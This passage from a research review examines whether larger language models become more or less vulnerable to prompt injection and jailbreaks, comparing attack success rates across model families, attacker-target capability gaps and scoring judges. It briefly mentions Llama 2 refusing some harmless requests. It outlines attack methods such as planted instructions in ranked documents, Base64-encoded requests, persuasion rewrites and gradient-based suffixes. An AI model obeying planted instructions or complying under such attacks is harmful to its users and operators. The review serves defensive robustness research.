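The product of understanding and compliance also describes prompt injection, where compliance means obeying the planted instruction. The earliest evidence on size comes from a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest. In one winning task, the prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any instructions they contain. After a few ordinary examples, the prompt gives a sentence that is itself an instruction, which the model should copy like the others.

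Performance followed an inverted-U curve, improving until models had used about 10²¹ floating-point operations in training, then getting worse in every model series. A series whose smallest model was already past that point showed only the decline. That is little computation by later standards, since training Chinchilla took more than 500 times as much.

McKenzie and colleagues think the smallest models couldn't do the copying. By about 10²¹ operations, they think, models could learn the pattern from the examples and copy the last sentence without acting on it, while still larger models followed instructions well enough to obey the planted one. In support of this, the models with the worst results at large scale included some that developers had trained further to follow instructions or satisfy human raters.

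The contest measured this task by the model's loss on the correct continuation, so a pass/fail score can't have created the reversal. But loss can exaggerate a change in behaviour. If the probability of the right word falls from 40% to 4%, the loss rises from 0.92 to 3.22, even if the model would have chosen a wrong word both times. The larger models did give wrong answers more probability, but we can't tell from the loss alone how many more injections would have succeeded.

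McKenzie and colleagues suggest that performance on some other tasks in the contest might eventually recover. A small model can do neither the real task nor an easier, distracting one. A larger model does the distracting task by mistake, and a still larger one might do the real task. In prompt injection, the largest model would understand the planted instruction and also recognise that it shouldn't obey. The ASR would then rise and later fall as models grew, as in the invented example.

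*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) found a similar reversal on a more practical task. The researchers asked models to translate questions, each with an added line telling the model to answer the question instead, and counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark. They tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, at four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy in translating from English into German and French peaked at one of the two middle sizes and then dropped sharply. Without the added line, accuracy generally improved with size, so the largest models could still translate.

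The drop wasn't inevitable at that size, since two later GPT-3.5 models, which the researchers treat as equally large, reversed it. The middle-sized of the three Llama 2 chat models did worst, and Google's T5 models showed no clear trend. When the prompt contained only an instruction to translate, larger basic Llama 2 models were easier to divert, but adding a single example translation removed most of that effect.

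### Injections that change a ranking

The most detailed results by size come from models that rank search results. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, planted instructions in documents that a model had not picked as the most relevant, and counted how often it then picked them. One attack directly told the model to choose the document containing the instruction. A subtler attack redefined relevance so that this document would fit. The table gives the ASR when the instruction came at the end of the document and the model chose between two documents or among four.

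| Model | Direct command, two documents | New definition, two documents | New definition, four documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
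| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% |

Google's Gemma 3 fits the threshold view well at the bottom of the size range. The 1B model could barely rank. It scored 0.23 on a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, well below the 0.51 of a traditional keyword search, and the attacks had almost no effect on its score. The 12B model scored 0.72 without an attack and about 0.16 on average with one. Qwen3 0.6B has fewer parameters than the smallest Gemma but ranked much better, at 0.55, and the direct command almost always worked on it. For this command, a model's ability to do the task seems to matter more than its number of parameters.

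Such a threshold needn't produce a sudden change. For the direct command, a straight line through the log-odds for the two smallest Gemma models, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts an ASR of about 90% for the 12B model, which had 95.5%. A line fitted to all three smaller models predicts 98.8% for the 27B model, which had 99.1%. The second prediction is easy, because almost any rising curve would be near 100% by that size. For the new definition with two documents, the same method predicts 98%, but the ASR instead fell to 71%.

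Qwen3 shows the clearest jump in any of these studies. With two documents, the new definition worked 8% of the time on the 8B model and 98% of the time on the 14B model, an increase that the smaller models' results did not suggest. On a second dataset, the rates were 11% and 97%. The jump remains, but the 8B figure depends somewhat on the set-up, since the original study that Yin and colleagues were reproducing found 27% for that model.

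Qwen3 could probably understand the instruction before the abrupt change between 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the 8B model chose among four documents, the same instruction worked 84% of the time (last column). Something about comparing two documents kept the 8B model from acting on it.

The ability to rank doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable, either. Flan-T5, a Google model family that processes the whole input in both directions before it writes anything, ranked about as well as several of the Qwen and Gemma models. But in the formats where it could give valid answers, no attack worked more than 8% of the time, at either 0.8 billion or 3 billion parameters.

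### A shallower curve

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 480 artificial injection prompts. The ASR was 32.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The fall at 14 billion is only weak evidence of another inverted U. It is 4.5 points, which is within the margin of error of about six points if we treat the results for the two largest models as independent samples. The researchers also compressed the 14-billion-parameter model to fit on their hardware, which may have affected its behaviour.

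Many of these injections asked for something simple, such as replying with a particular word, and even the smallest model could often do it. Harder instructions worked less well. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a separate set of injections succeeded 85% of the time in plain language and 45% in Base64. Encoding a request can help a jailbreaker get it past safety training, but an injected instruction may not trigger a refusal anyway, in which case encoding only makes it harder to read.

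Yu and colleagues also tested whether the model distinguishes instructions from data. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter model, and it told the two apart well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the model followed nearly half of the planted instructions in the test that compared model sizes. Although the classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses this information, it suggests that a model can have the information it needs to resist an injection and still not resist, so better understanding may not be enough to bring the ASR back down.

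### Thresholds without jumps

Most of this evidence supports the claim that an attack can work only if the model has a certain ability. It gives much less support to the claim that the resulting weakness appears suddenly. If the ability grows gradually, the weakness can too, as it did for Gemma 3 under the direct command.

A change of direction can also be gradual. McKenzie and colleagues found that models got better at resisting an injection and then worse, a pattern that fits a smooth curve. But a smooth reversal can mislead a developer making a forecast as much as a jump can, because every measurement before the turning point suggests that the trend will continue.

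The small number of models is also a problem. Sun and Miceli-Barone had no GPT-3 model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so the sharp drop they report could have been gradual. The evidence on coded jailbreaks is weaker still, because it comes mostly from commercial models whose sizes are secret, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in safety training as well as size.

A better test would use models of many sizes from one family, all with the same safety training. Researchers would send each model harmless encoded requests to measure how many it understands, then harmful requests in the same code to measure the ASR. That would show whether the ASR rises with understanding, and whether either rises abruptly. Handa and colleagues came closest by reporting decoding and attack success separately, but they tested only four models, from three companies.

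## The view that model size is the wrong thing to measure

According to the third view, a model's size does little to help a developer predict how easily attackers will break it. Some researchers think training matters more, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they refuse harmful requests. Others think the attacker's capability relative to the target's matters most. Both ideas have good evidence, but most of it comes from comparing models that differ in both size and training.

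### An early test of size and training together

In red-teaming, people attack a model on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, analysed 38,961 such attacks on Anthropic's early models. They compared models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

- a plain text predictor
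- a model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model with rejection sampling, which generates several answers and keeps those that a scoring model prefers
- a model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. For the other three versions, a nearly twentyfold increase in size made no clear difference, though some of them may have been hard to attack at every size.

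This design is better than most later ones because one company made all the models and used the same kinds of training at each size. The result suggests that size does help when the training teaches a model to refuse, perhaps because larger models learn more from that training, as Howe and colleagues proposed for their refusal task. Three sizes are too few to show whether the improvement was gradual.

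### Seven models from five developers

Later researchers have mostly compared models that others had already trained. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate (ASR) across seven open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, each given 250 harmful prompts. The paper concludes that size doesn't predict robustness, but seven models are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a fairly strong relationship.

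The results for individual models are better evidence that training matters. Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 62.0% and Qwen2.5-7B had 29.2%, although they are about the same size. Mistral-7B also complied with 46% of harmful requests that came with no jailbreak, while no other model complied with more than 4%. Its high attack success rate therefore seems to reflect weak safety training more than its size.

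The scores are uncertain. The judge, Phi-4-14B, was also the largest model tested, so it graded its own answers, and nobody has properly checked its verdicts against human ones. A second scoring method, which searched for refusal phrases, gave Llama 3.1 8B an attack success rate of 40.8%, compared with 18.4% from the judge. Much of that gap arose because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes and missed at least 49 refusals with curly ones. The correlation based on the phrase-matching scores is about −0.63, so the overall trend hardly changes, although some models move a long way in the ranking.

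### The cost of breaking 40 models

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attack uses the target model's gradients to find a short string of tokens that makes the model comply, and keeps searching until it succeeds. It eventually broke every model on all 100 test requests, so the useful comparison is how many rounds it needed. The table gives the average for five families.

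| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 2.0, 3.2, 4.2, 8.0, 17.4, 55.6 |
| Granite 4.1 | 3, 8, 30 | 12.9, 13.8, 19.3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 2.2, 4.6, 10.1, 7.9, 8.6, 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 3.6, 7.2, 19.9, 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7, 14, 32 | 2.1, 24.1, 6.1 |

Qwen2.5 became harder to break with each increase in size, and so did IBM's Granite 4.1, though over only three sizes. In the other families in the table, difficulty rose and fell as size increased. Xiu and colleagues call size a "significant yet incomplete predictor" of how hard a model is to break, which seems fair.

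Qwen2.5 comes in enough sizes for a rough test of abruptness. A straight line fitted to the five smaller models on log-log axes predicts about 24 rounds for the largest model, but the actual number was 56. For the median request, the same method predicts 20 rounds, and the actual number was 27. Most of the gap therefore came from a minority of requests that took very many rounds, while the typical request became harder at close to the expected rate.

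Training can make a large difference at a fixed size. DeepSeek and Alibaba each made a 32-billion-parameter model by further training the same pretrained Qwen2.5 model. Alibaba's version took 55.6 rounds to break and DeepSeek's took 6.1. At 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek's version took more rounds than Alibaba's, 24.1 compared with 17.4. Models of similar size from different families differed even more. Llama 3.1 8B took 1.6 rounds, while Google's Gemma 7B took 55.4.

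### Weaknesses in mid-sized models

In some model families, a mid-sized model was the easiest to attack, as in some of the prompt injection tests. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models from 13 families with another attack that uses the target's internals. The attack success rate peaked at 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. The researchers suggest that capacity may affect both how well a model understands a complicated attack and how well it recognises the harmful intent. They didn't test this, and they warn against reading the peaks as a capacity threshold.

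Xiu and colleagues needed about twice as many rounds to break the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the 7-billion one, whereas Wu and colleagues found the 14-billion model the most vulnerable in the family. This may be because Wu and colleagues generated their starting prompts with a modified version of Qwen2.5-14B, which could have made the prompts more effective against that model. The two studies also measured different things, since Xiu and colleagues kept attacking until they succeeded and Wu and colleagues used a fixed amount of optimisation. The effect of size seems to depend on the attack, even within one family.

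Wu and colleagues also compared 11 models with roughly 6 to 9 billion parameters. After optimisation, ASR ranged from 50.1% to 74.8%. Four of the models were built from versions of the same pretrained model, Mistral 7B, and these included both the lowest ASR (Mistral's own assistant) and the highest (OpenChat). Size can't explain this difference, and pretraining can explain little of it, so later training is probably the main cause.

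### New releases of frontier models

Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, so researchers can't directly measure the effect of size on these models. They can test the related hope that newer and more capable models will be harder to attack.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated attacks. In the persuasion attack, an attacking model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive. In the tree search, it tries several rewrites, drops the weak ones and refines the rest based on the target's answers. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Across both attacks, the attack success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

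Persuasion's success rate changed the most, from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Tree search's rose from 5.02% to 8.75%, partly because Fable 5 more often returned nothing. Among attempts that got a response, the rate rose from 9.7% to 12.1%. Fable 5.1 was less vulnerable to tree search on requests that threatened children's safety, where the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

Franco also tested Fable 5.1 months later, using a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both success rates by about the same factor, whereas persuasion rose far more. The factors might differ, though, because a one-shot attack has to work the first time, while a search can recover from a poor start. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question. Opus 4.8's ranking also depends on the judging rule, since it becomes the weakest model if one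 or two judges are enough. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule.

Anthropic's tests show that robustness can change in different directions in a single release. The *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least about as well as Opus 5 on every test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the safeguards used in the finished product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, while its scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of two earlier models.

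The same model can also be much easier to attack in one setting than another. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports success rates of 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, and about 31% in a browser before safeguards. The coding attacks on the two models may have differed, so the rise from zero to 7.03% doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was weaker.

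By July the browser figure had fallen to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is strong, but if the scenarios were independent, a true success rate of 2% would still produce zero successes about 7% of the time.

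The newest Claude models also show why size can't fully determine how exposed a product is to attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An attacker seeking help with a cyberattack would have to get past those safeguards in Fable, even though it has the same number of parameters as Mythos.

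Comparisons between companies also show large differences. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published jailbreaks on ten models, using the same judge. The average attack success rate was 9.1% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, 29.5% for GPT-5.1, 71.4% for Qwen3-14B and 74.5% for GPT-4o. Results also varied widely between attacks. One version of an attack called JAIL-CON worked 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 but never on gpt-oss-120b, while another attack, Mousetrap, worked 82% of the time on gpt-oss-120b.

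The choice of attacks probably made some older models look worse. In 19 of the 30 cases, Fang and colleagues took the attack's original result from a test on GPT-4o. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works on the model they tried, so a collection like this will tend to make GPT-4o look worse. Developers of newer models have also had time to train them against the older attacks.

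### The gap between attacker and target

Franco's change of attacker makes the targets harder to compare, but it also raises the possibility that robustness depends on the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models.

They used 22 open models as attackers, after fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. The 29 targets included commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, including the two in Franco's study. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers tried 50 harmful requests with up to 25 attempts each and kept the best method's result. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

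More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average attack success rate across all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.8. Success correlated more strongly with scores on the social science parts of the exam than on science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, though a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

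More capable models were also harder to break. The highest attack success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's exam score approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly once the target was ahead. An S-shaped curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83), excluding four early Llama models that did not fit.

### Why a smooth curve can look like a cliff

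To model the gap, Panfilov and colleagues put exam scores and success rates on the log-odds scale that Howe and colleagues used for attack success, but with natural logarithms. Log-odds are also called logits, and the capability gap is the difference between two of them:

gap = logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(target's exam score)

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line:

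logit(ASR) = k · gap + b

Here k sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6, and an attacker facing an equally capable target succeeds 31% of the time.

The ASR can seem to collapse even though the line has no break. As the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, 0, −1 and −2, the ASR falls from 94% to 72%, 31%, 7% and 1%. Each step divides the odds of success by the same factor, but the step from 1 to 0 lowers the ASR by 41 percentage points and the step from −1 to −2 lowers it by only six. A researcher who tested one target just behind the attacker and another just ahead might think some new defence had appeared between them.

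Plotting the results against exam score makes the fall look even sharper at high scores. A rise from 90% to 95% is nearly twice as large in logits as one from 50% to 60%, so a small improvement on a nearly perfect score corresponds to a large change in the gap.

An S-curve for each target is also compatible with the nearly straight line for attackers. The curves for different targets are steepest at different levels of attacker ability, so averaging them spreads the change over a wider range.

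### A forecast for human red-teamers

Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to predict how well human red-teamers would do against future models. They gave the human an assumed exam score of 89.8%. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Predicted ASR for the human |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

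If the forecast is right, manual red-teaming will become much less useful once models pass human ability. A developer might then see fewer successful attacks only because human testers could no longer keep up with the model, even though a more capable AI attacker could still break it.

The forecast depends heavily on the human score. That score, 89.8%, matches an earlier estimate for experts on MMLU, the easier exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed. The estimate also combined experts in different subjects, and no single red-teamer is likely to know every subject. If a person attacks as well as a model scoring 80%, the predicted ASR against a target at 89.8% is 10% instead of 31%. Errors in the exam's official answer key also matter, because a few can noticeably change the logit of a score close to 100%.

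The researchers also had to assume that automated attacks will keep representing what people do. But people learn from experience, can reuse a trick that worked on another request, and can get help from an AI model, which makes their own exam score matter less. Specialised training could also make a fairly weak model into a strong attacker without raising its exam score. Panfilov and colleagues found that better attack methods shift the curve, so an attacker can succeed against a target that is further ahead.

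The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were left out of the fit and all scored higher than every attacker. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone. However, of the curves fitted to other families, the one for Llama 3 was in a different place because those models had stronger safeguards. Before the test, a developer wouldn't have known which curve to use.

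The capability gap also means an unchanged model can become easier to break. On the median line, an attacker scoring 62% would succeed against a target scoring 70% about 20% of the time. If someone released an attacker scoring 80%, the rate would rise to about 54%. A developer who measured robustness only at release would miss this increase.

### The early Llama models

The four models that didn't fit the trend were Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B. All were much harder to break than their exam scores suggested. Panfilov and colleagues think the models' safety training was the reason. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 8B against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

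These exceptions weaken the claim that ability governs robustness. The three Llama 2 models cover a tenfold range of size and were all unusually robust, which suggests that their shared training was the cause. Among the other targets, exam scores may also partly reflect safety training, because more capable models tend to be newer and their developers have had longer to work on safety. The experiment can't separate the effects of ability and training, since nobody varied the targets' ability while keeping their safety training the same. The evidence on attackers is cleaner because each attacker faced the same set of targets.

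Robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Llama 3 8B resisted the human-like attacks unusually well, but Xiu and colleagues' gradient attack broke it in an average of 1.9 rounds, one of the lowest averages among their 40 models.

### When training is held fixed

Comparisons across model families can show that training affects vulnerability, but they can't rule out an effect of size. Suppose one developer trains its models carefully and gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% at 3 billion parameters and 10% at 8 billion. Another developer does less safety training and gets 60% at 14 billion and 45% at 32 billion. The larger model in each family is harder to attack, but a plot of all four models would show ASR generally rising with size. With a few more families, the plot might show no trend.

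The comparisons that come closest to holding training fixed do find some effect of size. Larger models were harder to attack among Anthropic's early RLHF models, in Howe and colleagues' refusal task and in Xiu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues' peak at 14 billion parameters is an exception. Even within one family, a developer may use different data or methods for different sizes. A developer that keeps its training fixed might find a usable trend with size for a particular attack, but changing the training could move the next model well off that trend, as happened when DeepSeek retrained Qwen2.5.

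## Whether apparent jumps come from the choice of metric

Most of the jumps and reversals in attack research are changes in the attack success rate (ASR), which is a pass/fail score. If Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about such scores applies to attacks, some weaknesses that seem to appear abruptly in larger models were growing gradually with scale, and better measurements of the smaller models would have revealed them.

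### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose a task has an answer of L tokens, and a model scores a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(whole answer right) = p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
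| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The loss per token, −ln p, roughly halves from each row to the next. If loss follows a power law, five models with these scores would be about evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of size. Loss falls steadily across the five models, but the share of perfect answers rises from almost zero to about three-quarters, mostly in two steps.

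A forecaster who knew how the score worked could have predicted this. In the formula, −ln(accuracy) is L times the loss per token, so it follows a power law too. Extending that power law from the first two rows gives 22% for the third, close to the actual 21%. Extending a straight line through the log-odds, which suited Howe and colleagues' attack curves, would give 61%. The data are perfectly smooth, so that error would come from using the wrong curve.

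Smaller models are harder to measure accurately. The first model gets about one answer in 800 completely right, so a 100-question test would give it a score of zero 88% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues name small test sets as a second cause of apparent jumps, and too few large models as a third.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps come from the choice of metric, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest size. When the paper scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

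They also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Claims of emergent abilities involved only four of its 39 main metrics, and two of those four accounted for more than 92% of the claims. One of the two gives a point only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, emergence on the multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also made small image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict metric.

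### Applying the argument to attacks

The p^L formula assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, though the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published curves. It is much less accurate for jailbreaks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites research showing that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of a response. A model that has begun with "Sure, here's" will usually continue, so a harmful answer of 300 tokens doesn't give it 300 separate chances to refuse.

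The formula fits attacks on agents better. If an injected instruction takes five steps and the agent completes each with probability 0.6, the attack succeeds 8% of the time. It succeeds 33% of the time at 0.8 per step and 77% at 0.95.

For jailbreaks, repeated attempts do more to sharpen the curve, because under ASR@N the model has to resist every one of them. With independent attempts and the same success rate for every request, 100 attempts give:

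| Success rate per attempt | ASR@100 | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 63% | 100 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 |

If these were four successive models, each would be ten times easier to break than the last. Someone who tried each of 50 requests once would probably see no successes until the fourth model, while someone who tried each request 100 times would see the biggest jump at the third. Both would be measuring the same steady change, but the apparent threshold would depend on the number of attempts per request. Real requests vary in difficulty, which spreads the rise over a wider range.

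A jump can also come from the way a model's tokens are selected. If developers set a model to always pick the most probable token, it will switch from refusing to complying when a compliant opening becomes more probable than a refusal, even if the probability of complying rises only from 49% to 51%. Averaging over many requests hides these switches if they happen at different model sizes, but not if they happen at the same size.

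That might explain the sharpest jump in the prompt injection results, from 8% to 98% between two sizes of Qwen3 in Yin and colleagues' test with two documents. If the smaller model gave the right document a slightly higher probability in most cases, and the larger one did the same for the planted document, a small shift in probability would have flipped nearly every result. If the larger model gave the planted document a much higher probability, the change was large by any metric. The two models' probabilities for each document would show which happened.

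### Scores without a cut-off

Several continuous scores could replace or accompany the attack success rate (ASR), but each leaves something out.

The first is the log-probability of a harmful answer, which Anil and colleagues used for many-shot jailbreaking. It can show a weakness growing long before any attack succeeds. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it usually measures only one wording of the answer, though a model could comply in many others. Like the loss in the inverse scaling contest, it can also exaggerate a change, since hardly any attacker would notice a probability rising from one in a trillion to one in a billion.

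Another option is the number of attempts an attacker needs, as in the last column of the table above. This is easy to interpret and can be measured without access to the model's internals. But some attacks never succeed within the attempt limit, and leaving them out would make the model look weaker than it is. The average can also depend heavily on a few very difficult requests, as it did for the largest Qwen2.5 model in Xiu and colleagues' study.

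Canale uses a similar measure for the defender, the amount of safety training needed to reach a fixed target. Reanalyzing Howe and colleagues' published data on Pythia classifiers, Canale found that the computation needed to bring ASR below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much. The exponent's 95% confidence interval is 0.42 to 0.78, and a different target might give a different exponent.

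Researchers can also grade how harmful or useful each response is. Nguyen and colleagues describe the scoring rule from StrongREJECT, the refusal test that Howe and colleagues used:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. The score runs from 0 to 1, but Nguyen and colleagues turned it back into pass/fail by counting only scores above 0.5 as successes. A response with ratings of 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one with ratings of 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and passes. If all of a model's responses made this small change, its ASR would go from 0% to 100%.

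Reporting the average score would avoid that but hide how the harm is distributed across responses. An average of 0.3 could mean that every response was slightly useful to an attacker, or that 30% were fully useful and the rest were refusals. The rule also ignores how dangerous the request was, so a detailed answer about picking a lock scores as highly as one about making a weapon.

### The judge can change the curve

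Apart from the choice between pass/fail and continuous scores, results can also depend on which judge scores the responses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. They counted a request as a success if the judge marked at least one of its responses as a successful attack. A search for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 100%, a classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%, and a language model using the StrongREJECT rule gave 50%. One of the researchers also checked informally by hand, without fixed criteria, and estimated about 42%.

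Which judge reports more successes depends on the attack, so treating one as stricter than the other can't correct for the difference. Across three models, the preference-trained classifier scored no attempts as successful for DeepInception, an attack that hides requests inside layers of fiction, while the StrongREJECT judge scored 37.3% as successful. For requests translated into less common languages, the classifier scored 62.7% as successful and the StrongREJECT judge 2.7%.

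These differences could reverse a trend with model size. Small models often ramble instead of refusing, and a search for refusal phrases will count many of those responses as successful attacks, while a judge that requires a useful answer will not. On the same responses, the attack success rate might fall with model size under the first method and rise under the second.

Repeated attempts also amplify a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent. If a model gives 100 harmless responses to each request, the judge will count about 63% of the requests as successful attacks. This is the same calculation as the third row of the ASR@100 table, but here none of the successes are real. A study with many attempts per request therefore needs a more accurate judge than a study with only one.

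Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how a judge's randomness affects ASR. They ran four jailbreaks against five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Llama Guard, a Meta model that flags harmful content, as judges. When a response had to be flagged ten times in a row to count, ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop follows the p^L formula, under which a response that the judge flags 90% of the time is flagged ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Repeating the check made no difference with the judge's randomness turned off, but at the highest setting they tested, the ten-check success rate of one attack fell from 86% to 32%.

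The larger judge also gave lower success rates than the smaller one, and the gap grew with the size of the model under attack, reaching 20 points at 70 billion parameters. Models therefore appeared to improve more with size when the larger judge scored them. Monteuuis and colleagues used only ten prompts in this test, so 20 points is two prompts, and they don't establish which judge was right. Still, the gap is a reason to check a judge against human verdicts at several model sizes, since its accuracy on small models may not hold for large ones.

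### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the metric critique doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Berti and colleagues object to the replacement score, which counts the edits needed to correct an answer. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, the score treats it as nearly right because only one digit is wrong, although the answer is off by 7,000. The score may improve smoothly because it measures resemblance to the correct answer more than ability to add.

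They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some of their results on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest. This objection is only partly convincing, because if the points fall on a predictable curve, a logarithmic axis is a fair way to show it, and the rise could have been forecast. But the rise is still large, and anyone using the model would notice it.

A stronger reply is that some jumps remain under continuous scores. Berti and colleagues list four tasks where earlier researchers found this, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. They also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. The models learned almost none of the biographical facts until the model size or the share of biographies passed a threshold, after which they learned them quickly.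 The transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous score.

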